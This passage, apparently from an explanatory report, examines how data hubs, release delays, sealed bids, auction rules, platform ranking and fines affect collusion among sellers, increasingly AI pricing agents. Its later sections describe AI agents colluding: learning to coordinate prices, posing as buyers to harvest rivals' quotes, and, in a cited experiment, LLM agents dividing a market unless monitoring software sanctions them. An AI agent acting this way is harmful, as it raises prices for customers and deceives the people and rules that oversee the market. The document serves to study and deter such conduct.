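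For the three firms quoting to one retailer, the usual view still holds. A firm that wants to cheat already knows that the others quote €6 and that the order is 900 parcels, so hiding past quotes would not make cheating less tempting. Secrecy could help the firms collude if they took turns winning and the losers did not know the winner's price. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a bidding cartel that kept the winning bid secret from the designated losers when it feared defection. A loser who wanted to undercut the winner then had to guess how low to bid, and might break the agreement without winning the contract.

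### Policing a cartel with totals

An industry total can also show a cartel that someone has cheated, as in the earlier example of weeks without parcels. Awaya and Krishna show that a total can help firms collude even if it doesn't identify the cheat. In their model, each firm sees only its own sales, which vary so much that collusion is difficult. Once a third party publishes accurate industry sales, the firms can earn almost as much as a monopoly. Competition authorities have been lenient towards sharing totals, partly because a cartel that cannot identify the cheat seems unable to punish it.

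This is because total sales usually vary less than each firm's sales. Suppose the delivery firms serve many small shops. A's weekly volume typically varies by 60 parcels, mostly because shops switch between carriers, while the total varies by only 10. B secretly cuts its price, takes 40 parcels from A and attracts 40 more from shops that would otherwise have made their own deliveries. A's loss is well within its normal range, but the rise in the total is four times the usual variation. A and C can respond with a price war without knowing who caused the rise.

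Publishing only totals does prevent some kinds of collusion. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, analyse cartels whose members see each other's sales but not prices, as in the lysine and vitamins cartels. In their model, punishing every firm equally does not sustain collusion, but firms can sustain it if those that exceed their quotas compensate those that fall short. These payments require each firm's sales figures, so publishing only totals would block this scheme, but not the one that Awaya and Krishna describe.

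Accused firms sometimes argue that they cannot have colluded because they shared so little data. Wolitzky told MIT News that this defence relies on the conventional view that cartels need a lot of data. A protocol designer should be equally cautious about assuming that a less detailed index is safer, especially if the sellers asked for it.

A hub is even more dangerous if it can vary how much detail it gives firms. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an intermediary that sees demand before the firms do and tells them whatever will maximise their joint profit. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is high, so if firms could see demand themselves, the cartel would have to lower its price at those times to prevent undercutting. The intermediary increases joint profit by reporting demand accurately when it is low and, above a certain level, reporting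 only that it is high. Firms then charge one price throughout the high range, and customers are worse off than if the firms had seen demand directly.

In the basic model, the intermediary never has to lie or reveal one firm's data to another, so minimum counts and noise would not necessarily stop it. The hub's designer should therefore fix the rule for combining data in advance and apply it whether demand is high or low. Neither the sellers nor an operator they pay should be able to change the rule.

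## When data is released and who receives it

After a hub chooses how to combine data, it must also decide when to publish the result and who may read it. Delaying publication is the more familiar safeguard, and both the 1996 safety zone and the Agri Stats settlement rely on it. How well delay works depends on how long a firm can cheat before its rivals find out.

### How long a delay would have to be

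The basic condition for collusion assumed that firms see a price cut one period after it happens. Suppose they see it only after T periods. A firm that undercuts the others slightly then takes the whole market for T periods and earns almost

π(1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1)) = π(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ).

After that, competition brings its profit down to zero. Keeping to the collusive price is still worth π/(n(1 − δ)), so collusion can last if

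δ^T ≥ (n − 1)/n.

If €1 next year is worth 90 cents today, three firms can sustain collusion with a delay of up to about 3.8 years. The limit is 6.6 years for two firms and one year for ten.

These delays are long because the gain from cheating is small compared with the profit it puts at risk. Suppose the delivery firms learn of each other's quotes after 13 weeks. If B quotes €5.99 while A and C quote €6, it earns €1,791 a week instead of €600, and gains about €15,500 before the others react. It then permanently loses €600 a week, which is worth about €289,000 today, so a 13-week delay is far too short to make cheating worthwhile.

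### Why weeks or months can still matter

The calculation assumes that the market will last forever. If there is a 50 per cent chance each year that it ends, perhaps because the retailer buys its own vans, the yearly discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.45. A delay of about six months would then be enough to break collusion among three firms. A sales manager who expects to change jobs next year may be just as impatient, even if the firm's owners are not.

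Contracts can add to the delay. If B wins a shop with a secret discount and a one-year contract, A cannot win the shop back until the contract ends, even if it learns of the discount after a month. Delay can also make it harder for rivals to tell whether a quote was a deviation, because a three-month-old quote may reflect fuel prices or van shortages that have since changed.

However, firms may not need the hub to detect a price cut. In the 13-week example, A and C would carry no parcels in the first week and would know immediately that someone had undercut them. T in the condition is the time until rivals have good evidence from any source, so delaying the hub's data matters only if that data would otherwise have been their first good evidence.

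That is more likely when demand is noisy. In the earlier example with many small shops, A's weekly volume typically varied by 60 parcels, and B's secret price cut took 40 parcels a week from it. If the variation is independent from week to week, A's total over nine weeks typically varies by 180 parcels, and B's price cut reduces it by 360. A would have fairly strong evidence of the cut after about nine weeks. With accurate industry totals published every Monday, A would detect it after one week. Delaying the totals by nine weeks removes most of this advantage, and a longer delay adds little.

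### When later release helps a cartel

Delay can also make collusion easier. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) studies partners who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. If the partners observe each other perfectly, faster reporting helps cooperation, as a lower interest rate does. If they observe each other imperfectly and the interest rate is low, faster reporting makes cooperation harder.

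Suppose a hub's weekly report on a noisy market is "bad" 10 per cent of the time when every firm keeps to the collusive price, and 30 per cent of the time when one firm cheats. Cheating earns a firm an extra €200 a week. If the firms start a price war after every bad report, cheating raises the chance of a war by 20 percentage points, so the war must cost each firm at least €1,000 to deter cheating. At that level, the 10 per cent of reports that are bad when nobody cheats cost each firm an average of €100 a week.

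If the hub releases two weekly results together, and the firms start a war only if both are bad, the chance of a false alarm falls to 1 per cent. Cheating in one of the two weeks raises the chance of a war to 3 per cent, so a war costing €10,000 is enough to deter cheating. False alarms now cost each firm €100 every two weeks on average, or €50 a week.

| Weeks in each release | Chance of a false alarm per release | Cost of a price war that deters cheating | Average weekly cost of false alarms |
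|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | €1,000 | €100 |
| 2 | 1% | €10,000 | €50 |
| 3 | 0.1% | €100,000 | €33 |

The firms cannot get the same benefit from weekly reports by agreeing to start a price war only after two bad weeks. A firm that saw a good report for the first week would know that no price war could follow, and could cheat safely in the second. When both weeks' results are released together, a firm has to decide whether to cheat in the second week without knowing the first week's result.

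The benefit has limits. With four weeks in each release, the same rule would require a price war costing €1 million, but €600 a week for ever is worth less than €300,000 at a yearly discount factor of 0.9, so the firms would have to use a less strict rule. The benefit also depends on the firms being patient and having no better evidence of their own between releases. The three firms that quote to one retailer do have such evidence, because a firm that loses the order knows it at once. Firms that serve many small shops might not, so publishing their noisy index monthly instead of weekly could spare them price wars that would have benefited the shops.

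### Matching the delay to the market

A fixed delay such as 45 days cannot suit every market. A designer can instead estimate how long the data remains useful to a rival, using three periods:

- L is how long a price or contract stays in force.
- R is how long a firm keeps the same pricing rule, such as an agent's program or prompt.
- S is how long rivals would take to notice a price cut from their own sales.

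Until L has passed, a rival can read a current price from the data. Until R has passed, it can use old prices to predict new ones. Before S has passed, the data can expose a price cut that the rival has not yet noticed. A reasonable starting point for the delay is therefore

D = max(L, R, S).

The table applies this to four markets with invented figures.

| Market | L | R | S | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
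| One retailer, weekly quotes | 1 week | 4 weeks | 1 week | 4 weeks |
| Many shops, weekly prices | 1 week | 4 weeks | 9 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Many shops, annual contracts | 52 weeks | 4 weeks | 9 weeks | 52 weeks |
| Agents that reprice every minute | 1 minute | 4 weeks | 1 day | 4 weeks |

The Agri Stats minimum of 45 days, a little over six weeks, would be long enough for the first and last of these markets but too short for the other two.

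The life of a price, L, is not enough to set the release delay when agents reprice every minute. A rule based only on L would let the hub publish each price after one minute. If the 900 weekly parcels arrived at an even rate, a firm that undercut its rivals for one minute would win less than a tenth of a parcel before they could respond. An agent might also keep the same prompt for four weeks and set about 40,000 prices in that time. A rival's agent could learn from a detailed record of those prices how the first agent responds to a price cut and whether it would follow an increase.

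The formula may still give too short a delay if new prices resemble old ones. A designer can check this with past data. If the correlation between one week's price and the next is 0.9, and the link weakens at a steady rate, a price explains about 43 per cent of the variation in prices four weeks later and 6 per cent after 13 weeks. The test fails if colluding firms quote €6 every week, because last year's price then predicts this week's exactly. Delay cannot hide that price, though it can make it harder for the firms to catch one that undercuts it.

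Delay also makes the data less useful to some recipients. A delivery firm deciding whether to buy a van can probably use figures from last month, but a shop negotiating today needs current ones. This is a reason to give buyers and sellers the data at different times.

### Sealed offers and live displays

The timing of the offers also matters. Suppose the delivery firms post their quotes on a live display before the retailer places its weekly order. If B cuts its price from €6 to €5.99, the other agents can match it within seconds. As with published promises to match, B wins no extra parcels, so it has no reason to make the cut, however little it cares about future profits.

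With sealed offers, all three firms submit a quote by a deadline and the buying agent opens them together. B can now win the whole order by quoting €5.99, because its rivals can't respond in time. The discount factor needed for collusion returns to 2/3. An open display helps when firms are competing, because B can see A's offer of €4.60 and beat it with €4.50. Sealed offers don't let B revise its quote this way, but they stop rivals from immediately matching a firm that undercuts the collusive price.

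Firms that make offers simultaneously can still collude if they can study the results. Petrol stations in Perth, Australia, had to report each day's prices to the authorities the day before. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) cites research which found that the stations took twelve years to learn to use this system to coordinate effectively. Pricing agents could search for a way to coordinate much faster, so a protocol that uses sealed offers should also limit what losing bidders learn afterwards.

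### Deferred publication in electricity and bond markets

Electricity markets differ in how soon they publish generators' offers. Alberta's hourly report appeared within minutes, Australia's national market publishes offers the next day, and the Texas grid operator generally waits 60 days. A long delay lets researchers and regulators check the market without giving generators each other's current offers, although rivals can still use old offers to learn how a generator behaves.

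In the US corporate bond market, dealers report their trades to the industry regulator FINRA, which publishes the price almost immediately. For a very large trade, FINRA at first reports only that the size is above a certain limit, and it publishes the full size months later. This delay protects dealers, who provide a useful service by buying large blocks of bonds. A dealer who has just bought a large block needs time to resell it, and other traders could exploit that need if they knew how many bonds the dealer held.

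A delivery protocol could also set a separate delay for each field. For example, it could show shops an average price on Monday, hold back data on volumes for nine weeks, and keep customers' names private.

### Denmark and Chile, where publication raised prices

In October 1993, Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete, hoping that builders would use the data to find better deals. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, studied the results. Sellers had public list prices but gave confidential discounts, which averaged more than a quarter of the list price. The authority collected invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions and published each plant's list price, average price and average of its five lowest prices, usually after a delay of about three months.

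Average prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 per cent. The January figures came out on 8 April 1994. Between April and July, prices rose by 20 to 25 per cent around Aarhus, where the four plants studied had most of the market. Price differences between plants also shrank, from as much as 30 per cent around the average to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the largest discounts disappeared.

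Albaek and colleagues considered whether a recovery in construction could explain the increase. Concrete production rose by almost 20 per cent in 1994 but remained below its 1991 level. In 1987, when production was more than 50 per cent higher than in 1994, plants used only about 41 per cent of their capacity. The price of cement, the main ingredient, fell. But the researchers had no earlier prices and no comparable regions where prices were not published, and the increases were much smaller in the two other regions. Even so, the sudden jump in Aarhus is hard to explain without the published discounts. It also fits the delay condition, under which a three-month delay is far too short to stop a few patient firms from colluding. The authority stopped publishing in 1996.

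The evidence from Chile is stronger because the government introduced publication in stages. From March 2012, petrol stations in the Santiago region had to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. The rest of the country joined between April and July. Luco compared stations in six cities before and after they joined, using those that had not yet joined as a control group. Margins rose by about 9 per cent on average, or 6.5 pesos a litre, and the increase was similar across the main brands.

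Publication raised margins by about 12 per cent in the poorest areas and lowered them by about 4 per cent in the richest. To explain the difference, Luco used data from a phone app that recorded where users searched for petrol prices. Margins rose with search intensity at low levels and fell with it at high levels. This is a correlation, and the data don't show whether a driver or a station manager made a given search. But the pattern fits a model in which publishing prices helps stations watch each other everywhere but makes them compete only where enough drivers use the information.

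Drivers had little reason to look for the cheapest local station. Luco estimated that a driver who filled a 50-litre tank every week would save between $8 and $38 a year by using it instead of choosing a station at random. The average station earned about $27,000 more in 2013 because of the higher margins.

### Germany and Israel, where publication lowered prices

German petrol stations have had to report price changes in real time since 31 August 2013. The cartel office passes the data to consumer information services, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, compared German stations with French ones, which had published prices since 2007. Their German prices from before the change came from drivers' reports to a phone app. Publication reduced petrol prices by about 2.7 per cent and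 diesel prices by about 1.8 per cent. The effect later settled between 1 and 2 per cent.

The main brands already required their stations to check local rivals' prices several times a day, so sellers learned little from publication. Petrol prices fell further than diesel prices, which also suggests that buyers were responsible for the fall. The same stations sell both fuels, but diesel drivers cover almost twice the distance each year and have more reason to compare prices. Before publication, they sent about 64 per cent more price reports per car to the app. Petrol drivers therefore had more to learn from publication.

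The effect also depended on public attention, and was largest in January 2014, when online searches for price comparison apps were still common. After a Munich radio station began broadcasting the lowest local prices, petrol prices in its area fell by another 0.2 per cent and diesel prices by 0.5 per cent. Broadcasts by a station near the Czech border had no clear effect, perhaps because drivers who cared about price already bought cheaper fuel across the border.

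Not every study of Germany agrees. *The impact of the market transparency unit for fuels on gasoline prices* (Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth, 2017) compared Germany with other European countries and found that petrol and diesel prices rose. However, Montag and colleagues also compared Germany with the rest of the European Union and found that prices fell. Horvath's *Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels* examined 6,834 stations and found that margins fell by 1 to 2 cents a litre. The most recent study, *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025), shares an author with the 2017 paper. Using data up to 2018, it found that prices fell by 2 to 3 cents in Germany, found no notable effect in France, and linked transparency measures to higher petrol prices in Austria. Most of the evidence supports a modest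 fall in Germany, but the same policy has not lowered prices everywhere.

In Israel, supermarket chains had to post the price of every item in every store online from May 2015. Ater and Rigbi (2019), in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, hired a survey firm to collect prices in stores before the rule took effect. They then compared the changes with four control groups:

- the same products on the chains' own shopping websites, where prices were already public
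- products in a basket whose prices a consumer organisation already published
- the same products in drugstores, which were exempt from the rule
- the same products in small grocery stores, which were also exempt

Prices fell by 4 to 5 per cent in all four comparisons. The fall was largest in expensive chains and in stores with little local competition. Chains also began to charge the same price in all their stores.

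Few shoppers used the new price comparison websites. Newspapers and broadcasters did use the data, because it made price surveys much cheaper, and discount chains cited the surveys in their advertising. Shoppers therefore benefited from the data, because they could learn which chain was cheapest without looking up any items themselves.

### Why the results differ

The four cases differ in design as well as outcome.

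| Case | Data published | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | Each plant's invoice prices, about three months late | None | Prices up 15–20% |
| Chilean petrol | Each station's price within 15 minutes | Regions that joined later | Margins up 9% |
| German petrol and diesel | Each station's price in real time | French stations | Prices down 2.7% and 1.8% |
| Israeli supermarkets | Every price in every store, kept up to date | Four groups of products | Prices down 4–5% |

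What sellers learned explains the pattern better than the speed of publication, since prices rose after both slow publication in Denmark and fast publication in Chile. Danish concrete firms could not see each other's discounts before publication, while German petrol stations already watched each other closely. It also matters whether the data affects where people buy, either directly or through intermediaries such as the Israeli media.

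A model used by Montag and colleagues gives the effect on buyers a simple form. Some buyers know every price and choose the lowest, while the rest choose a seller at random and buy unless the price is above their limit. Sellers know all this and do not collude. If φ is the share of buyers who compare prices, c is the cost and v is the most a buyer will pay, the average price paid is

c + (1 − φ)(v − c).

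Suppose many small shops buy delivery that costs sellers €4 per parcel, with a price limit of €7. If 15 per cent of shops compare prices, the average price paid is €6.55. If a public price list then reaches a random 20 per cent of shops, some of which already compared prices, the informed share rises to 32 per cent and the average price falls by 51 cents to €6.04. If 30 per cent of shops had already compared prices, the same list would lower the average by only 42 cents. Publishing prices therefore helps buyers more when fewer of them already compare prices, provided that the list reaches them and does not also help sellers collude.

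### Which sellers may read the data

The US Department of Justice objected to the Agri Stats reports partly because only sellers could read them, which gave sellers an advantage in negotiations. A protocol could reverse that advantage by giving current data to buyers and only old or combined data to sellers.

Cutting off just one seller's access to price data may be worse for competition than treating all sellers alike. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) examines a petrol market after a competition case was settled, when one firm lost access to detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices and the others kept it. Competition weakened and margins rose.

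Their explanation is that being unable to see rivals' prices can commit a seller to not reacting quickly when those prices change. Suppose seller A can no longer see what sellers B and C charge, but they can still see A's price. B and C know that A will be slow to react if they cut their prices, and A knows that they will respond to whatever it charges. If customers have some loyalty to each seller, A can set a high price and expect B and C to raise theirs too, since they can charge more without losing many customers to A. A protocol should therefore apply the same access rule to every seller in a market, including those that refuse to contribute data or settle a case separately.

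### When buyers' agents read every price

The main obstacle in Chile was that few drivers would search for prices to save a few dollars a year. Buying agents could remove it, because an agent can check every price for almost nothing. In the model with small shops, if every shop used such an agent, φ would be 1 and the average price would fall to the cost of €4.

But that model assumes that sellers compete. Suppose instead that the three delivery firms agree to charge the shops €7. Each earns €900 a week. A firm that undercuts slightly wins all the shops that compare prices and keeps its third of the others, so it earns 900 + 1,800φ. If the firms then go back to competing, each earns 900(1 − φ). Colluding is at least as profitable as cheating if

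900 ≥ (1 − δ^T)(900 + 1,800φ) + δ^T × 900(1 − φ).

This simplifies to δ^T ≥ 2/3 for any φ above zero. Buying agents increase both the gain from a price cut and the loss from the price war that follows, and in this model the two effects cancel out. Buying agents can even shorten T, because firms easily notice a rival's price cut when shops leave them immediately. Luco's model is more favourable to buyers, because petrol stations differ in location and quality, and the price they can sustain together falls as more drivers become informed.

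There is still little direct evidence on AI agents. The studies of petrol and supermarkets concern people using websites, phone apps and advertising, and even the 2025 study of European fuel markets has no data after 2018. In the auction experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, sellers under pressure from management still obtained high prices although buying agents could see every offer. But the five buyers had no large order to offer a seller that undercut the others, and the experiment did not compare them with buyers who saw fewer prices.

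Buying agents make it much easier to collect private quotes instead of relying on published prices. Governments put petrol prices online because millions of drivers could not ask every station for a quote. A shop's agent can ask delivery firms A, B and C for private, binding quotes in a few seconds and choose the lowest. The shop can compare every price without a public list, while each firm sees only its own quote and whether it won the order. In a noisy market, a firm that lost an order could not be sure why.

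Sellers could try to get round this by posing as buyers. If A's agent could register as a shop, it could ask B for a quote every hour and build a live list of B's prices. The gateway can make this harder by checking each buyer's company against the registry of market roles, and by limiting how many quotes an account can request without placing an order. The limit should not be too strict, because an honest shop may need to turn down several quotes before finding a good one.

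## Making collusion unprofitable through market rules and penalties

Withholding data and restricting messages make collusion harder, but some cartels can collude with very little data or communication. *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) describes how a cartel could enforce an agreement without observing any of its members' prices, sales or costs. A protocol therefore also needs rules that make collusion unprofitable even if the agents talk freely. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to write such rules for participants who pursue their own interests and know things the rule-maker does not.

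A survey by Laffont (1997), *Collusion et information asymétrique*, starts with a supervisor who might take a bribe to hide what he has found. He stays honest if his reward for reporting it is at least the gain from hiding it divided by the cost of arranging the bribe. A rule-maker can therefore raise the reward for honesty, reduce the gain from collusion, or make bribes harder to arrange.

### Contracts that leave nothing to gain

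Rivals that do not know each other's costs find it harder to collude. Suppose two firms want whichever has the lower cost to take each order and share the profit. Each can gain by misstating its cost, so the cartel has to pay its members to be truthful. Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, built this problem into the theory of contracts. They assume two firms with two possible types, such as high or low cost. They also assume that an outsider who knows neither firm's type arranges the deal, and that the firms always honour it.

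If the firms' costs are unrelated, the buyer in this model can prevent collusion without paying more. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, found that the buyer must pay more to prevent it when the firms' costs move together, as they would if both firms bought the same fuel. If the firms did not collude, the buyer could check one firm's reported costs against the other's, but colluding firms can coordinate their reports.

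In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) found a more general method, which they call "selling the firm" to the colluding group. Their two-supplier example can easily be adapted to delivery. Suppose only A and B bid for the 900 parcels, and each has a private cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between €4 and €5 per parcel. In an ordinary auction, the lower bidder wins and is paid the higher bid, which averages €4.67 per parcel. If the firms collude, the loser bids €5 and the retailer pays €4,500 instead of about €4,200.

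Under Che and Kim's rule, the lower bidder still delivers, but the retailer pays a fixed €4.67 per parcel to the higher bidder, who then pays the lower bidder the amount of the lower bid. If A's cost is €4.20 and B's is €4.80, their best bids are about €4.57 and €4.77. A delivers and earns €330, while B keeps 10 cents per parcel, or €90. Because the retailer pays €4,200 whatever the firms bid, the firms can increase their joint profit only by having the one with the lower cost deliver, which the auction already does.

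A buyer sometimes does better by not choosing the outcome that is cheapest to produce, for example by refusing high bids to keep prices down. Colluding firms would then prefer a different outcome, but paying each other to reveal their costs would take more money than the change would bring in. The buyer would lose this protection if the firms could prove their costs to each other.

The method works for any number of firms with unrelated costs. If costs are correlated, it fails with two firms but works in many cases with three or more. It also depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real market:

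- The firms accept the contract before they collude. If they can collude earlier, A and B may both stay away when their costs exceed €4.67, which happens one time in nine.
- They can bear losses. With costs of €4.80 and €4.90, the losing bidder receives €4.67 and pays out €4.77.
- The retailer knows how likely each cost is. If it overestimates costs, it sets the fixed price too high.

### A reserve price and an outside bidder

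A reserve price, the most a buyer will pay, is simpler. Suppose a parcel costs A, B and C €4 each to deliver, but expensive fuel raises this to €5.20 in one week out of ten. Without a reserve, a cartel could charge almost €7, the retailer's cost of delivering a parcel itself. A reserve of €5 would limit the cartel to €5 in a normal week. In an expensive week nobody would bid, and the retailer would have to make its own deliveries.

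| Average weekly cost to the retailer | Firms compete | Firms collude |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | €3,708 | €6,300 |
| Reserve of €5 | €3,870 | €4,680 |

The reserve price costs the retailer €162 a week if the firms compete and saves it €1,620 if they collude, so it is worth having if the chance of collusion is above about 9 per cent. It reduces what the firms can gain by colluding but does not make collusion less stable, because the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion is 2/3 at any price above cost.

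The retailer could avoid the weeks without bids by tying its reserve to a public fuel index. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) also uses information from outside the bids. It addresses the strongest kind of collusion, in which bidders act as one company and can freely exchange goods and money.

An outside bidder also limits the cartel. Suppose firm D, from the next city, can deliver for €4.80 and is not in the cartel. If D bids its cost, the other three must quote slightly less to win, and the retailer pays about €4,320 instead of the €5,400 it would pay at €6. According to *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (2007), one bidder outside the cartel can be enough for a well-designed auction to match the best result achievable when no one colludes, even if the others coordinate on whether to bid.

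D will stop bidding if it never wins. The retailer could guarantee it 90 parcels a week at €4.80 each, which costs €72 a week more than buying them at €4. The retailer also needs to check that D is independent, since A could set up a second company to pose as an independent bidder.

The rule for tied bids also affects how easily firms can collude. *Collusion in Unrepeated, First-Price Auctions with an Uncertain Number of Participants* describes how a cartel works when its members cannot pay each other. They all bid the reserve price and let the auctioneer's tie-breaking rule determine the winner. In the delivery example, the buying agent splits tied orders equally, so the cartel's members share the profit without having to arrange it themselves. If ties always went to one named firm, the cartel would need a plan for taking turns.

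### Directing customers to cheaper sellers

An online marketplace can influence prices by choosing which sellers its customers see. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) used theory and simulated Q-learning sellers to study two rules for doing this. One directs customers to sellers with lower prices, and the other also depends on past prices.

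Under the simpler rule, the platform shows only the cheaper seller, or one at random if they tie. The table compares this with showing both sellers in the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues used. The buyers' gain is how much 100 customers value their purchases beyond the price they pay.

| | Both sellers shown | Cheaper seller shown |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Most profitable collusive price | 1.93 | 1.80 |
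| Buyers' gain under competition | 72 | 100 |
| Buyers' gain under collusion | 33 | 29 |
| Minimum discount factor for collusion | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The rule makes collusion somewhat harder, and it helps buyers a great deal if sellers compete. If sellers are patient enough to collude anyway, buyers lose slightly, because the lower price does not make up for having only one product to choose from.

Johnson and colleagues' theoretical results are more encouraging, because they show that large benefits are possible even when sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude. In their simulations, however, achieving these benefits sometimes required rules that depended on past behaviour and treated sellers unequally. These rules led to low prices by stopping the algorithms from taking turns to serve customers and splitting the profits.

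Suppose A, B and C all charge small shops €6 on a platform that gives all the orders to the first firm to undercut the others. That firm keeps the orders until it raises its price or a rival is at least €1.50 cheaper. If B cuts its price to €5.50, A and C can win the orders back only by charging €4 or less, which earns them nothing above their normal return. B earns €1,350 a week instead of €600, and its rivals have no profitable way to punish it. Each firm has the same reason to cut its price first, so the price should fall. The drawback is that a newcomer offering €4.50 would get no orders while B charged €5.50.

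The platform may not want lower prices. If it takes a 10 per cent commission on 900 parcels, it earns €540 at €6 per parcel and €360 at €4. According to research described in the University of Washington's *When AI Algorithms Conspire*, recommendation systems that maximise revenue tend to show more expensive products, and sellers' algorithms learn that they can charge more without losing visibility. A fixed fee per parcel would remove the platform's incentive to favour higher prices, and could lead it to prefer lower ones if they attracted more orders.

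Amazon already disciplines sellers by making their products less visible. It can remove a product's Buy Box, the panel through which most shoppers buy. *Determinants and Effects of Buy Box Suppression on Amazon* (Gleason, Zhang and Wilson, 2026) found that affected products immediately dropped in search results, lost all their advertising placements within 12 hours and had sales ranks 12 per cent worse after 48 hours. It found no short-run effect on competitors' prices, so a severe penalty for one seller does not necessarily lower prices across the market.

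Such rules can also break the law. *A Price Conscious Marketplace and Market Efficiency* reports that Germany's cartel office issued a preliminary decision in February 2026 against Amazon's price controls, which include hiding offers that Amazon considers too expensive. The decision gave Amazon nine months to stop or change the practice. A buying agent that chooses the cheapest suitable quote for its customer avoids giving a platform this control over prices.

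### Fines and rewards for reporting

A fine deters collusion if the chance of paying it, multiplied by its size, is at least as large as the gain. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write this as

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that evidence triggers a sanction, S is the expected loss from the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. The probability and the profit must cover the same period. Each delivery firm gains €600 a week by colluding at €6, so a 10 per cent weekly chance of a fine requires a fine of at least €6,000. At 2 per cent, the fine must be €30,000. If the detector also wrongly flags honest firms in 1 per cent of weeks, the larger fine costs each of them €300 a week on average.

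A high price alone is weak grounds for a fine. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that a cartel exists only if rivals would respond to a price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. An agent might also charge too much because it misunderstands the market, which calls for a different remedy. In Cahyono's trial of the pricing market, new GPT-6-Luna agents initially set prices above even the monopoly price, so replacing a colluding agent with a new one raised prices.

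Leniency programmes make collusion riskier by giving immunity to the first firm to confess. Idowu and colleagues cite a cartel of truck makers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

Suppose A expects to earn €15,600 from six more months of collusion and faces a €50,000 fine if caught. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is €5,000, so A continues. If A also sees a 30 per cent chance that B or C will confess first, A's chance of a fine rises to 37 per cent and the expected fine to €18,500, so A does better to confess before they do.

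Idowu and colleagues suggest that a platform could give immunity to the first agent that stops colluding and hands over its records, with smaller benefits for later reports. Firm A might abuse this by sending firm B's agent a proposal to charge €6 and then reporting B for receiving it. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) tests a safeguard in simulations of agents controlling robots. An agent that reports collusion pays a deposit, which it loses if a check finds the report false. Across 1,000 runs of each condition, reporting was the most profitable choice for a colluding agent, and false reports were unprofitable. This shows that the payments work as intended for agents that maximise their reward, provided the check is accurate, but not whether a company would let its pricing agent report the company.

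### Exclusion and replaceable agents

A platform can also exclude agents that collude. Idowu and colleagues propose first limiting whom an agent may deal with, then excluding it temporarily, and finally excluding it permanently. The World Bank similarly excludes contractors, and barred Colas Madagascar for two years over an airport project.

Exclusion can hurt the customers it is meant to protect, because collusion is easier to sustain among fewer firms. If the retailer bars C, only A and B remain, and the minimum discount factor for collusion falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Fines avoid this by keeping all three firms in the market.

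Exclusion also fails if the firm can return under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that the operator of an agent without a verified owner can abandon it and create another at little cost. If a new identity costs €100, exclusion costs the firm little more than €100, far below the €6,000 needed in the earlier example.

The penalty should therefore fall on the company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to an accountable owner, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same one. This would also expose A if it set up D as a false competitor. A platform could also require a deposit, but a large deposit would keep out the small entrants that make collusion harder.

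Records that agents provide about themselves are unreliable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined feedback in a public registry of agents on several blockchains. On one of them, Base, 92.6 per cent of the feedback that claimed proof of payment appeared to come from fake identities, the same rate as for feedback with no evidence. The registry did not check whether the claimed payment had reached the agent under review.

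### An experiment with enforced sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared written rules with enforced penalties in a market where two agents, each running a firm, decide how much to produce. They based the market on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues. Each firm can make two products, one for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the product that is cheaper to make is different for each firm. A product's price is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it the two firms produce. Under competition, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price is $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheaper product, they can produce 60 units each, sell them at $70 and earn $1,800 each. The agents cannot send messages, but they see past prices, quantities, profits and market shares.

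The researchers tested three sets of conditions:

- With no rules, the agents were told only to maximise long-run profit.
- With written rules, the prompt banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. It warned that the firms' decisions might be monitored.
- With enforced sanctions, ordinary software looked for simultaneous changes in output, unusually similar output, high concentration and specialisation. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally a suspension. Firms could earn relief by changing course, and each saw its own status and its rival's.

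They ran each set of conditions 90 times, 15 times for each of six combinations of models. They graded collusion from 0 to 4, using two measures. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares in a product, and specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between products. The table shows how far each measure exceeded its competitive level, so 0.49 means 49 per cent above it.

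| | No rules | Written rules | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded strong or severe (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded severe (4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialisation of the more specialised firm | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
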